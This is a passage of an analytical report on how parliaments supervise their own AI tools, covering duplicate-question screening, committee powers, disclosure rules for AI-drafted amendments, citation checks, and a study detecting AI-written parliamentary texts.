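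On 28 August, the Conservative member Kevin Hollinrake followed up question 2113 by asking what assessment the Commission had made of the tool's accuracy. In his answer of 11 September, published by UK Parliament, Smith said the Table Office found the tool helpful and would demonstrate it to any interested member. He gave no error rate and did not say whether anybody had measured one.

The offered demonstration would be of some use because a member could test the tool on her own examples, such as the two questions about bus routes in Derby and Luton, to see whether it confuses them. She would learn what kinds of mistake it makes, but a few examples could not show how often it makes them in ordinary use.

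Everyone in the chain replied fairly quickly. But the Commission, which is supposed to supervise the administration, answered a question about accuracy by giving the opinion of the office that uses the tool.

### What a member can find out by formal means

A written question can establish that a tool exists, what it is for and who makes the final decision. It can also produce figures if the member asks for them precisely. Hollinrake could have asked how many questions the tool had flagged since May, how many of those the office had carded and how many the members had then withdrawn. He could not ask his original question again, because the rule against repeated questions applies to that one too, and the Table Office would use the tool when processing it.

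If the Commission declined to give the figures, a member would have no right of appeal. A witness to the UK parliamentary committee's inquiry contrasted this with freedom of information requests, where a person can ask for an internal review and then go to the Information Commissioner. The Freedom of Information Act covers the House of Commons, so a member could request any test results that the administration holds, but this would not help if no tests had been done. The Speaker can also certify that parliamentary privilege exempts the results.

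A point of order is faster. The member asks the presiding officer in the chamber whether something breaks the rules. Bhatti told the committee that members often use points of order to complain about ministers' answers, and that the Speaker often replies that he is not responsible for those. The Speaker is responsible for deciding which questions are admissible, but by convention members complain to him privately about a refused question. A point of order could put a complaint about a tool on the public record, but it would not oblige anyone to disclose the similarity score or the list that the clerk saw. The member would also have to suspect the tool, and the office need not explain on the card how it found the earlier question.

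A challenge to a ruling carries more weight, but it comes later. In the US House of Representatives, a member can appeal against most rulings from the chair, and the House votes on the appeal. In the Commons, a member can challenge the Speaker only through a formal motion, for which she has to find debating time. The debate may bring out the Speaker's reasons, but it is unlikely to reveal what software the clerks used to prepare their advice. The vote then settles whether the ruling stands without establishing whether the tool was right. Most mistakes by a duplicate tool would never get this far, because if the member withdraws her question after a card, the Speaker makes no ruling for her to challenge.

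These procedures suit a member who already suspects that something went wrong with her own question or amendment. They are a poor way to find errors that nobody has noticed, or a pattern spread over thousands of decisions.

### Why a low-risk tool may need no more

People who favour the existing arrangements can accept these limits and still argue that a low-risk aid needs no more than those arrangements. A member who receives a card can explain by telephone why her question about Luton is not the same as the one about Derby, and the clerk can then let it through. The government estimates that a missed duplicate costs a department £219 on average, so regular audits could easily cost more than the errors they prevented. The Table Office is also working under a savings programme, and documenting a tool takes time that its clerks could spend helping members.

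This argument is a good one when applied to the duplicate tool as the Commons uses it. The member hears about the problem before she loses her question, and she knows better than anyone what she meant to ask. The argument is much weaker for a tool that groups amendments or proposes the order of votes, because a member may never learn that a different grouping was possible, and nobody invites her to discuss it.

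Somebody also has to decide that a tool is low-risk and keep that judgement up to date, because the same software may be riskier in a busier office. The safety of the duplicate tool depends on clerks having time to read the questions it lists. Nick Beech, one of the clerks who gave evidence, recalled his manager telling him ten years ago that 30 good questions made a good contribution to the team's work, but the figure is now 130.

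Even for a low-risk tool, the Commission could have given Hollinrake a better answer with little effort. Clerks already look at the matches the tool lists, so they could record how often they reject one and how often a member persuades them to let a carded question through. These figures would leave out duplicates the tool misses, but those do members less harm. The Commission could ask the Table Office for the figures without new powers or a new body.

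## The view that a committee of members should supervise the tools

Even with good error figures for the duplicate tool, somebody would still have to decide which errors matter more. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a higher threshold cut the wrong flags from 19 to six but also cut the duplicates found from 45 to 35. Departments would then answer ten more repeated questions, which would cost £2,190 at the government's estimate of £219 each. The public would pay about £168 for each of the 13 wrong flags avoided.

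A clerk can do this arithmetic, but the result does not settle whether £168 is too much. A minister whose department has to write the answers may think it is, while a member who submits hundreds of questions may disagree. People who want a committee of members to supervise AI tools argue that this is a political choice, so elected members should make it and answer for it. They can make the same argument about grouping amendments, because the number of groups may determine how many separate debates the chamber holds, and no test can show which number is correct.

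A committee could also protect the clerks. Clerks keep the trust of all parties by staying out of politics, so they can't easily defend a controversial threshold in public. If a cross-party committee had approved the duplicate tool's threshold beforehand, its Conservative members could have explained the tool to colleagues who blamed the government for it, or taken up their complaint.

Governing boards also consist of elected members, but they are less suited to this job than a committee. A board usually has to deal with buildings, security and pay as well, and mostly meets in private. It is also responsible for buying the software, so it would be checking its own decision. A committee can publicly question the people who use a tool and publish what it learns.

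Members have an interest in the results, and a majority could choose settings that suit it. If the committee could also reopen the grouping of particular amendments, members would negotiate over every group. The proposal works better if the committee supervises only the tool's settings, its tests and whether it stays in use, while the presiding officer continues to make the decisions on individual amendments and questions.

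### Italy's committee and its inquiry

Italy's Chamber of Deputies has made an existing committee of members responsible for AI. The Supervisory Committee on Documentation Activities is part of the Bureau, the Chamber's governing board. On the Bureau's behalf, it supervises the offices that prepare research, briefings and publications. In February 2024 it had 12 members, six from the governing parties and six from the opposition. Its chair, Anna Ascani, is a vice-president of the Chamber from the opposition Democratic Party.

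The Chamber of Deputies' *Using Artificial Intelligence to support parliamentary work* (2024) is the report of an inquiry the committee held from April 2023 to January 2024. Some committee members spent five days in Seattle and San Francisco meeting technology companies and researchers. The committee also heard 14 experts. Seven came from universities and research institutes, and the other seven worked for Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic, whose models a parliament might buy. None of the experts was a clerk or another regular user of the Chamber's own tools.

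The committee proposed eight principles for AI in parliamentary work and described them as open to discussion. Several, such as security, training and the public interest, are very general. The transparency principle is more useful to a supervisor because it would give Parliament all the information and rights it needs to explain how its AI systems work. The Chamber could use it to reject a supplier that refused to disclose how its product had been tested. Another principle requires human control at all times and requires anyone who chooses or uses an AI system to be able to account for their decisions.

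The report also describes the Chamber's existing tools, but not entirely consistently. According to the foreword, a person must still check the quality of these systems' output before its final release. A later chapter describes software that has classified questions, motions and similar documents since the 1990s. Staff used to confirm its labels, but the process gradually "became fully automated" and now feeds the databases on the Chamber's website. Staff may check the databases in a general way without confirming each label. The committee did not explain how full automation fits with its principle of constant human control.

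The committee also used AI in its own work. AI systems prepared the lists of points on which the experts had agreed and disagreed, as the foreword states.

### A competition for new tools

The committee presented the report on 14 February 2024, according to ANSA's *Fontana, IA sia strumento per servire l'umanità e non viceversa* (2024). On the same day it opened a competition for generative AI projects. The rules, set out in the Camera dei deputati's *Manifestazione d'interesse per la raccolta di proposte per l'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale generativa*, list postgraduate students, researchers, university centres and research bodies as eligible entrants, but not companies.

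There were three categories. Two had a prize of €10,000 each, one for tools to help staff prepare research for deputies and the other for tools to help deputies write bills, motions and questions. The third, with a prize of €5,000, was for ideas to make the Chamber's documents easier for the public to use.

Entrants for the two larger prizes had to build a prototype, study whether the tool was feasible and propose a way to measure its results. Their project had to follow the committee's eight principles, and they had to declare that it respected fundamental rights, data protection law and the EU's forthcoming AI regulation. These conditions were sensible for a competition but would be weak for using a tool in real procedure, because the developers declared their own compliance and proposed their own measures of success. The report set a higher standard for regular use, under which generative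 AI systems should pass tests showing that they respect the principles before Parliament adopts them in its work.

The Chamber could use the winning entries as a basis for its own software. This would put the committee in an awkward position, since it would be supervising tools it had helped to choose. Members who have announced a winner and appeared in public with the developers may not want to hear that the product makes mistakes.

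### The guidelines for deputies

On 30 July 2026, the committee began to examine draft guidelines on AI for deputies and their staff. The committee planned to adopt the 33-page draft in September, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*. The four main rules were to keep human control, protect confidential data, check sources and disclose when AI had significantly affected material for external use. The chair said in an interview, published as *Ascani* in Il Sole 24 Ore, that the committee would first review the text and consult experts.

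The guidelines seem to have taken longer than planned. L'Opinionista's *Camera* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the committee had "recently" adopted them. By then they had grown to 56 pages, according to Briotti's *IA alla Camera, cosa prevedono le linee guida all'utilizzo* (2026).

The final version is quite practical. It advises deputies not to put unpublished drafts or political strategies into chatbots, and lists 18 questions to ask before, during and after using AI. It suggests using an ordinary search engine for well-known facts, partly to save energy and water. It also invites each deputy to adopt a policy for her staff. An invitation respects her free mandate, but she can decline it. The Chamber published the guidelines on its internal portal, so voters can't easily find out what their deputies have been advised to do.

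These guidelines mainly cover how deputies and their assistants use AI. A deputy who follows them all will use her chatbot more carefully, but she will learn nothing about how often the Chamber's own software misclassifies motions or missorts amendments. One principle in the draft could also apply to the Chamber's tools, namely that the amount of human oversight should depend on the content and its effects.

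### What the Italian committee can do about a tool

According to the report, the committee draws up general guidelines for the offices that produce documentation, makes proposals and gives opinions to other bodies of the Chamber, sets criteria for outsiders' access to documents, and approves the publications plan.

None of these lets the committee stop a tool. The committee could probably use its guidelines to tell the research offices not to rely on a particular system. It is less clear that it could do the same for the software that sorts amendments, which is hardly documentation in the usual sense.

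The list also omits a right to see test results. The report does say that the committee scrutinises the documentation offices, so the committee has good grounds to ask them for results. But if nobody had tested a tool, the committee would need the power to order a test, which the list does not include.

The committee has heard from suppliers in its inquiry, but they came as invited experts. The Chamber could compel a company to give evidence by setting up a committee of inquiry, which would have the powers of a judicial authority under Article 82 of the Italian constitution. That would be a very drastic way to oversee a classification program.

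The words "in particular" introduce the list, so it may not be complete. The committee's position inside the Bureau may also matter more than its formal powers, because the Bureau runs the administration and can act on the committee's advice. This position makes the committee more influential than the list suggests, but less separate from the people who buy and run the tools.

### Three British committees

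Three House of Commons committees could claim oversight of the duplicate tool. The Procedure Committee examines how the House conducts its business, including the rule against repeated questions. The Administration Committee considers the services the House provides, including software. The Modernisation Committee, created in July 2024, looks at procedures, standards and working practices.

The Modernisation Committee has so far done little about AI. None of the 18 recommendations in its first report, published in December 2025, explicitly mentions AI, according to *Modernization Without AI?* by ModParl (2026), a newsletter on parliamentary reform. ModParl also found that work on AI was going on elsewhere in the institution. The Procedure Committee came closer to examining the tools when it heard from the head of the Table Office, but it did not ask how accurate the duplicate tool was.

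Some complaints don't clearly belong to either committee. For example, a member may object that her question about Luton has been flagged as a repeat of one about Derby. A complaint about the rule should go to the Procedure Committee, while the Administration Committee seems more suitable for one about the software. But her complaint is about the 80% threshold, a software setting that affects how staff apply a rule. Either committee could take it up or reasonably leave it to the other.

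All three committees mainly make recommendations. When the House administration replied to the Modernisation Committee's 18 recommendations, it made clear commitments on five, absorbed eight into existing work, and modified or postponed the other five. ModParl notes that those last five tended to involve procedure or to need agreement from political actors, and concludes that the committee is most effective when it speeds up changes that are already workable inside the institution. Eighteen recommendations on other subjects are not much evidence about AI, but they suggest that a committee may have the least success in procedure, where the tools matter most.

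The Modernisation Committee has one advantage over the others because its chair, the Leader of the House, controls much of the House's time and can table the motions needed to change a rule. But the Leader is also a minister, and it would look bad for a minister to supervise the software that screens questions to ministers.

### The United States and South Africa

The US House of Representatives has put more of this authority in one place. The Committee on House Administration oversees the officers who run the House's services, and in September 2024 it approved an AI policy for the whole House. Like other standing committees of the House, it can issue subpoenas, which legally require people to provide documents or testimony. In March 2024, one of those officers, the chief administrative officer, barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because of the risk that it would leak data to outside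 cloud services. The committee could question the officer about that decision.

The House also has a tool that compares bills and amendments with existing law, which bears much more directly on legislation. The Chamber of Deputies reported in 2024 that the tool was 90% accurate. A committee could usefully ask what that figure measures. If it is the share of legal references that the tool interprets correctly, the tool would misinterpret five references on average in a bill with 50.

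The American arrangement also has a gap, because a different committee, the Committee on Rules, is responsible for the House's rules of procedure. The House also needed more than one small committee to reach this point. ModParl contrasts the British approach with that of an earlier bipartisan committee on modernising Congress, which made more than 200 recommendations and focused much of its effort on staff, technology and data.

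In South Africa, a 2009 law requires parliament to oversee its own financial management, and a joint committee of the two houses does this by examining parliament's plans, spending and annual reports. This committee would be well placed to ask why a tool cost twice its budget or why nobody uses it. But it would have little reason to look further at a tool that arrived on time and within budget, even if the tool grouped amendments badly.

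### Committees that look outward

Several parliaments are discussing committees on artificial intelligence, but these would mostly examine AI in society. Legree (2026) reported on 1 December, in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, that a proposal for a standing committee on AI in Canada had attracted interest from several parties. The MPs involved are struggling with a large number of studies on how AI affects different industries and groups. A specialised committee could take over some of that work without examining the software that the House's own clerks use.

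In June 2026, 45 members of the European Parliament asked its president and the leaders of the political groups for a standing committee on AI and robotics. Their letter, *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues, 2026), discusses competition with the United States and China, health care, jobs and autonomous weapons. The proposed committee would monitor technology, strengthen parliamentary oversight, develop a European strategy and help keep regulation up to date. The letter does not mention the Parliament's own AI tools. Five of the signatories already have some responsibility for those tools because they are vice-presidents of the Parliament and sit on the Bureau that runs its administration.

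On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on the institutional aspects of AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), members want AI in the EU institutions to stay under human oversight, and they reject purely automated political decisions. They also asked for an "AI observatory" within the Parliament.

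*MEPs propose an Observatory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a budget-neutral body that would help committees assess AI legislation after its adoption and analyse the effects of AI. The paper does not mention any role in checking the Parliament's own tools. The Parliament could later add one, because the resolution covers AI inside the EU institutions, but a research body without new money would struggle to test a platform such as EPGenAI Hub, which has models from several companies.

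The Parliament's Committee on Constitutional Affairs may be a better candidate, because it is responsible for the rules of procedure and also handled this resolution. In April 2026 it invited national parliaments to a meeting where the rapporteur, Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, presented the draft. The European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026) lists the subjects as international cooperation, a possible convention on AI, cooperation between parliaments and the effect of AI on elections. The agenda did not include the AI tools that parliaments themselves use.

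### The powers a committee would need

To supervise tools properly, a committee would need more than the right to write a report about them:

- The administration would have to inform the committee before staff start using a tool in procedure, and again before a change of model, supplier or threshold. Otherwise members have to rely on somebody asking the right written question.
- The committee would need to see test results and be able to order new tests. For the duplicate tool, it could ask clerks to search a few hundred past questions by hand and compare their list with the tool's. This would reveal the duplicates that the tool misses.
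- It would need access to the logs, which are the stored records of what a tool suggested and what staff did next. Some logs contain members' unpublished drafts, so staff may have to remove names and texts first.
- It would need answers from suppliers. A summons has little force against a company in another country, and a contract works better. The chamber can make it a condition of purchase that the supplier answers the committee's questions, permits tests and gives notice before it changes the model.
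- It would need a way to suspend a tool, or at least to make the governing board decide in public within a few days whether to keep using it.

Suspension is the most difficult of these. The clerks of the Table Office could go back to searching for duplicates with their older tools, but the staff of the Italian Senate could not easily go back to sorting amendments by hand. If the committee switched off their software in the middle of a large bill, the delay might do more harm than the software's error. The administration would need to keep an earlier version of such a tool that it can restore, and the committee should normally act between bills.

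The committee would also have to stay out of disputes while they are happening. A party that expects to lose a vote has a reason to allege a fault in the voting list that morning. One solution is for the presiding officer to keep her power to correct the list at once, and for the committee to find out afterwards why the tool made the mistake.

### Members' time and expertise

Members have little time for this work, which wins few votes and competes with bills, constituents and the committees that make the news. The Italian guidelines ran late even with a vice-president of the Chamber in charge, and they were only a document, while regular supervision would have to continue for years.

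The amount of work depends on how many tools the committee tries to cover. It could leave office tools to the administration and limit itself to the few that affect what the chamber admits, groups, orders or records. If there were four such tools, and staff sent a two-page report on each every three months, members would have 32 pages to read in a year. They would need much more time when something went wrong, but they would also be most willing to spend it then.

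A more serious objection is that members lack expertise, although part of the job doesn't require any. A member can decide whether 13 fewer wrong flags are worth ten more repeated questions without knowing anything about machine learning. But she needs help checking those numbers, especially if they come from the office that uses the tool or the company that sold it.

Italy's committee dealt with this by appointing a panel of technical experts for its competition. The panel could ask entrants for more information and a demonstration of the prototype. It awarded up to 24 points for technical merit, and the members awarded up to 12 more for quality. A supervising committee could divide the work the same way, with experts running the tests and members deciding what to do about the results.

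The scoring also shows a limit of relying on experts. The Camera dei deputati called reliability and the control of AI errors essential, but the accuracy of a tool's output was worth at most four of the 36 points, the same as the number of languages it supported. An expert panel can apply such a scale perfectly and still choose an inaccurate tool, so members have to consider what the experts will measure before the tests begin.

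Elections create a further problem, because departing members take what they have learned with them. Italy's inquiry followed a similar one in the previous parliament, yet its first expert, in April 2023, began by explaining what artificial intelligence is. This was not necessarily wasted time, because generative AI had changed the subject since the earlier inquiry. But a committee that has to start again after each election will depend heavily on its permanent staff, and in most chambers those staff work for the same administration that runs the tools.

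## The view that the limits belong in binding rules of procedure

A committee can advise members to check what a chatbot tells them, but it can't refuse an amendment because they ignored the advice. Suppose a member's chatbot invents a "Tenants' Security Act 2019" and she cites it in her amendment to the renting bill. Even if this breaks guidelines that tell her to check her sources, her amendment is still in order, so staff will number it, publish it and put it on the voting list like the others.

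Some people want to put limits on AI into the rules of procedure, where they could work like the deadline for tabling amendments. An amendment that arrives a day late normally fails, however good it is, and a member can raise a point of order if staff let it through.

Guidelines also have the least force over members, who table the texts, because members, unlike staff, are not the chamber's employees. Many chambers find it hard to agree on even a non-binding policy. In COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, seven respondents named the lack of a formal AI policy, or difficulty in adopting one, among their main challenges. They included the European Parliament and the Spanish parliament, whose draft guidelines still needed final approval in February 2026.

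### The European Parliament's AI-written amendments

Officials of the European Parliament are worried about a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which refer to laws that do not exist. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Politico's report of an event on 4 November at which the Parliament's leaders discussed the problem. Metsola, the Parliament's president, told members that drafting an amendment with AI could not replace a real debate with colleagues. She also said the public should know when lawmakers have used AI, so that it can hold them to account.

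Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general, described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, which Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA* identifies as ChatGPT. The Parliament's lawyers then needed two days to prove the advice wrong.

Neither account gives the number of AI-written amendments. In July, committee chairs also pointed to recognisable drafting styles. A false reference is good evidence that nobody checked the text, but people also mistype references, and a familiar style can come from a party template or a lobby group. The rise is probably real, given how many people in the Parliament use AI every day, but its size is unknown. The two-day case concerned bad advice rather than a false reference, and the accounts do not connect it to a particular amendment.

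Since 2024, the Parliament's staff have had to label work they produce with AI. Members have no such duty for amendments, questions or speeches. The administration is revising the staff rules and preparing new guidelines, which Chiocchetti promised to present to the Parliament's leadership soon. The guidelines will ask people to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check all work before it goes out. A month after Chiocchetti's promise, the administration did not appear to have published them.

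The Parliament can enforce part of this without changing any rules, because it controls the equipment. *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Parliament has already switched off built-in AI features on tablets. Its own platform will give members a safer place for confidential drafts. But members will still be able to use commercial tools for less sensitive work, and tablet settings cannot make them check citations or disclose that a chatbot wrote a speech.

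Making those duties binding on members would require a change to the rules of procedure, according to Le Monde Informatique. Stanciuc and Kitson write only that it may. A proposed change would go through the Committee on Constitutional Affairs and then to the plenary. Under Article 232 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Parliament adopts its rules by a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720.

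The Parliament's resolution on AI, adopted eight days after the event, received 405 votes, and a majority of that size could change the rules. In the resolution, members also proposed adding a right to "algorithmic transparency" to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Brussels Times explains this as clearer information about how automated systems make or influence decisions. The same members would be consistent if they accepted some transparency about their own amendments. But a disclosure rule, unlike a vote for a general principle, would bind them every time they tabled a text.

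### Conzutti's case for rewriting the rules

In *Artificial Intelligence and Parliamentary Democracy*, Conzutti (2026), a constitutional lawyer at the University of Trieste, supports binding rules for a more hopeful reason. Conzutti thinks AI could help the Italian parliament recover influence it has lost to the government. Ministers can draw on their ministries' information and staff, while members often depend on what ministers tell them. With its own AI tools, a chamber could prepare independent briefings and estimate a bill's effects before voting. The rules of procedure would make the use of these tools legitimate as well as limit it.

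Conzutti proposes two principles. Under "institutionalisation", the chambers would build AI services inside their own administrations, and trained officials would examine every request to the systems and every output, a check Conzutti calls a "humanity reserve". Under "complementarity", AI could only assist elected members. A bill would gain no authority from being well drafted by a model, supported by the data or backed by thousands of people on an online platform.

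The argument for complementarity has a weaker and a stronger part. The weaker part is Conzutti's claim that no current algorithm can reproduce the negotiation between different world views that produces a law. This may not stay true for long. The stronger part is that the Italian constitution gives legislative power to people whom voters have chosen, so a model would have no right to decide even if it could negotiate well.

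Article 64 of the Italian constitution lets each chamber adopt its own rules, and Conzutti wants a comprehensive overhaul that goes beyond the stages AI affects most directly. This is unlikely to happen quickly. The basic structure of both chambers' rules dates from 1971, and the chambers have since preferred piecemeal changes. When Italy reduced the number of its parliamentarians, the chambers mainly adjusted the numbers in their rules, although it was a natural occasion for a larger reform.

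The humanity reserve would also take a lot of staff time at busy periods. If 3,000 amendments arrived before a night sitting and an official spent one minute on each result from the sorting software, the review would take 50 hours. A chamber would have to employ many more people or decide which results need a careful reading. The article does not settle what should happen when an official skips the review, which a binding rule has to specify.

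### Chile's colour-coded declaration

According to Rey, Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires every institutional document to carry a colour-coded declaration of how far AI was involved. A document in the fully automated category loses its institutional value, and nobody can cite it as an official source, even if everything in it is correct.

This sanction applies to the document, so the Chamber doesn't have to discipline anyone or prove that the text contains a mistake. It could be useful with a tool such as the one the Chamber designed to work out what majority a bill needs. An official could not present an answer taken straight from the software as the Chamber's position. Somebody would first have to work through the law and take responsibility for the conclusion.

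But authors have a reason to avoid the worst colour. An official who changes two sentences in an automated memo could declare it "assisted" to protect its standing. The Chamber would have to set a minimum amount of human work, and somebody would have to check that it was done.

It is also unclear whether "institutional documents" include the bills and amendments that deputies table, or only the administration's own papers. For the administration, the Chamber's Commission on AI and Data-Processing Policies, which Carmona Aguirre and Sanchez Rivera (2025) mention in *From Valparaíso to Latin America*, might be able to do the checking. For deputies, the rules of the Cámara de Diputadas y Diputados de Chile provide for an ethics and transparency commission, sanctions and a list of duties, but it is an open question whether a false colour would breach any of those duties.

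### A proposal for European guidelines

Parliaments could save some effort by sharing a model rule. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from the national parliaments of 46 countries, seemed a possible source of one. A PACE motion from March 2025, *Use of artificial intelligence by parliaments*, asked the Assembly to examine the subject and consider preparing guidelines based on best practice. It mentioned biased data, opaque systems and the concentration of expertise in a few large companies.

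The motion named the Assembly's Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights, but it is unclear what became of the motion. *The Research Service has joined the discussion on the AI dilemmas* (2025), from the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine, reports that European officials discussed AI in parliaments at a Brussels seminar that October. One of the organisers came from a parliamentary research network linked to the Assembly, but there is no evidence that the seminar was a response to the motion. Even if the Assembly adopted guidelines, each parliament would have to write them into its own rules before they bound anyone.

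### Four possible rules

A chamber that wanted binding limits could choose from at least four kinds of rule. The officials who would enforce them mostly exist already.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Who would enforce it | Possible consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the use of AI in a text | Members and staff | Staff who receive the text, and an ethics body for false declarations | Staff hold the text until the declaration arrives; a false one leads to a reprimand or fine |
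| Verify every legal citation | Whoever tables the text | Staff who receive it, with an appeal to the presiding officer | The text goes back for correction and cannot reach a vote until then |
| Reserve certain decisions to people | The administration and the presiding officer | The presiding officer, and the governing board for repeated breaches | The automated decision has no effect, and a person takes it again |
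| Reconsider a decision without the tool on request | The administration | The presiding officer | The decision stays suspended until a second official has reviewed it |

The free mandate matters mainly for the first two, because the others restrict the administration and leave members free to work as they like.

### Disclosure and the free mandate

A member can object that how she prepares an amendment is her own business. She doesn't have to declare that an aide wrote it or that a relative suggested it. In many chambers she doesn't even have to declare that a lobby group drafted it, though voters might care more about that than about whether she used a chatbot.

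But the free mandate has never exempted members from all duties. They must meet deadlines, keep to speaking times and put amendments in the required form. In Germany, where the constitution explicitly protects the mandate, members of the Bundestag must disclose their outside income. Several members challenged this duty before the Federal Constitutional Court, but the challenge failed in 2007 because the judges split four to four. A disclosure rule can therefore be compatible with the free mandate, though the tied vote shows how contested the point is.

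AI use is only partly comparable to outside income, which may show who has influence over a member, while AI use mostly shows how she works. The argument for disclosure is stronger when a tool does more than polish the wording, for example when it suggests the policy or supplies the legal reasoning. A ban on drafting with AI would be much harder to defend than a disclosure rule, since it would restrict which aids to thought she may use. Conzutti argues that because Article 67 of the Italian constitution forbids binding mandates, members may reject proposals collected from citizens on online platforms and answer to voters for doing so. By the same reasoning, a member should be free to accept a chatbot's suggestion, as long as she answers for it.

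### Proving that AI wrote a text

A disclosure rule needs a way to catch people who break it. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) tests how well software can do this, using ministers' written statements to the UK Parliament and motions by members of the Swedish Riksdag.

For each country, the researchers took 1,400 texts written between 2014 and 2021, before chatbots were widely available. They had a language model summarise each text and then write a new one from the summary, to imitate a politician who starts with a few key points. From the original and AI-written texts, a program learned a weight for each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, based on how typical it was of AI writing. To classify a new text, the program adds up the weights and labels the text as AI-generated if the total is zero or more. Anyone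 can inspect the weights, which is important if the result may lead to an accusation.

The share of Swedish motions that the program labelled as AI-generated rose from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26. Among the British statements, it rose from 0.13% in 2021 to 2.1% in the first four months of 2026. Suvanto and colleagues also found at least one AI-like paragraph in 9.4% of the Swedish motions and 15.5% of the British statements from the latest period. They searched all the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found no disclosure of AI use.

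They call this silence an "egregious violation" of guidelines from various organisations, though they note that none is binding. That is harsh on a Swedish member who may never have heard of the guidelines. But the result supports the case for a rule, because leaving disclosure voluntary seems to have produced almost none.

The program is much better at measuring trends than at proving breaches. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so any text from that year that the program flagged was almost certainly a false match. Checking whole texts produced only one false match in each country's first period, but checking by paragraph wrongly flagged about 1% of the Swedish motions and 2.4% of the British statements. A chamber that used the paragraph method to enforce a disclosure rule would accuse innocent authors at about those rates. Suvanto and colleagues could bring the rate close to zero with a stricter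 threshold, but the program then left about 18% of the British texts from 2021 unclassified.

AI use is even harder to detect in amendments. The study left out Swedish motions shorter than 2,000 characters and ignored paragraphs of fewer than 30 words, because short texts give the program too little evidence. An amendment that changes "two" to "four" has no style to detect. The program might do better with the written justification that accompanies some amendments, but a member could write the justification herself and have a chatbot write the amendment.

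The European Parliament would face a further difficulty because many members draft in a language that is not their first. Suvanto and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI detectors are biased against second-language writers. A detector could therefore be more likely to flag a Latvian member's English text than an Irish member's. People are no better at identifying AI text. In most of the studies Suvanto and colleagues review, human readers did about as well as they would have by guessing.

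A chamber should not punish anyone based on an AI-text detector's result alone. It could use a detector to estimate how common AI drafting is and check whether declarations match that estimate. To show that a particular member made a false declaration, it would need other evidence, such as an admission or a chatbot's instructions left in the text by mistake.

### When every text has a label

Disclosure also becomes less useful as more people use AI. Suppose 90 of 100 amendments are labelled as AI-assisted. The labels would barely help a clerk who has time to check only ten carefully decide which ten to choose. They also wouldn't help a voter tell whether her representative had thought about an amendment or pasted it in.

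A broad definition makes this worse. Translation software, grammar checkers and search engines now use AI, so a rule covering any use would soon apply to almost every text. A narrower rule can apply only where AI "significantly" affected the text, as the Italian guidelines do, but then each member decides what is significant. If members can be fined for a false declaration but not for an unnecessary one, cautious members will always declare that they used AI.

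Without a sanction for failing to disclose AI use, members have a reason to keep quiet about it. Suvanto and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of British respondents did not support parliamentarians' use of AI assistants, so a member who declares her use may lose votes to a colleague who says nothing. This may help to explain why no text in the study disclosed any AI use.

The form would produce better information if it asked whether AI drafted the operative words of the amendment, whether it supplied legal research, and who checked the result. A clerk could then concentrate on amendments where AI had supplied the legal research and only an assistant had checked it. The European Parliament could start by finding out how its staff have used their labels since 2024. If nearly all their documents carry the same label, or hardly any carry one, extending the rule to members is unlikely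 to achieve much.

### Checking the citation instead of the author

A rule on citations would avoid most of these problems because it would apply no matter who or what wrote the text. It would require that every law cited in an amendment exist and be cited with the correct number and article. An amendment citing an invented "Tenants' Security Act 2019" would break the rule whether the citation came from a chatbot, an assistant or a lobby group.

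Staff could enforce this when the text arrives. EU legislation has standard reference numbers in a public database, and programs such as the Italian Senate's Linkoln can already recognise references. If the software can't find a law, a clerk checks by hand and, if the reference is wrong, returns the amendment to the member. The sanction is small but effective, because the amendment can't go to a vote until she corrects it. This hardly conflicts with the free mandate, since the member can still propose what she likes and only has to identify the law correctly.

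The rule would need a short period for corrections after the deadline, because otherwise a member could lose her amendment over a typing error discovered an hour too late. Clerks would also need discretion over foreign laws, very recent acts and pending bills, which the database may not contain. The checking software would itself be an AI tool that affects admissibility, and it would produce some false matches.

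Citation checks would catch only the simplest mistakes, because a real law may not say what the member claims. The European Parliament's two-day case might have passed the check if ChatGPT had cited real provisions and misread them. The chamber could ask members who rely on a legal argument to name the exact provision that supports it. This wouldn't prove the argument right, but the lawyers would know which text to read first.

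It also would not reduce the number of amendments. A member could still produce a thousand with correct citations, and translators would have to translate them all. If volume is the main problem, a limit on the number of amendments would address it more directly than any rule about AI, though it would also restrict members who write their amendments without AI.

### Decisions that only a person may take

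Rules can also restrict the administration's tools. A chamber could require that a named official decide whether to refuse an amendment, group it with others or remove it from the voting list. Similar rules could cover voting, signing documents and certifying the official record.

If such a rule covered the routing of members' requests, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies could not let software send them automatically when its score exceeds 90%. If it covered classification, Italy's Chamber of Deputies would have to put staff back into a process it has fully automated. It is not obvious that either change would be worth the effort, so the chamber should choose one by one which decisions the rule covers. A general ban on automated decisions, which is roughly what the European Parliament's resolution calls for in politics, would leave staff to argue about what counts as a decision.

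Whether the sanction has any effect depends on when the breach is discovered. If a member discovers before the vote that software dropped her amendment without any official's approval, the presiding officer can restore it. Once the bill has become law, there may be no remedy. British courts, for example, will not examine how Parliament passed an Act, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Pickin v British Railways Board* in 1974. Staff would therefore have to record who took each reserved decision and let members see the record before voting begins.

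### Reconsideration without the tool

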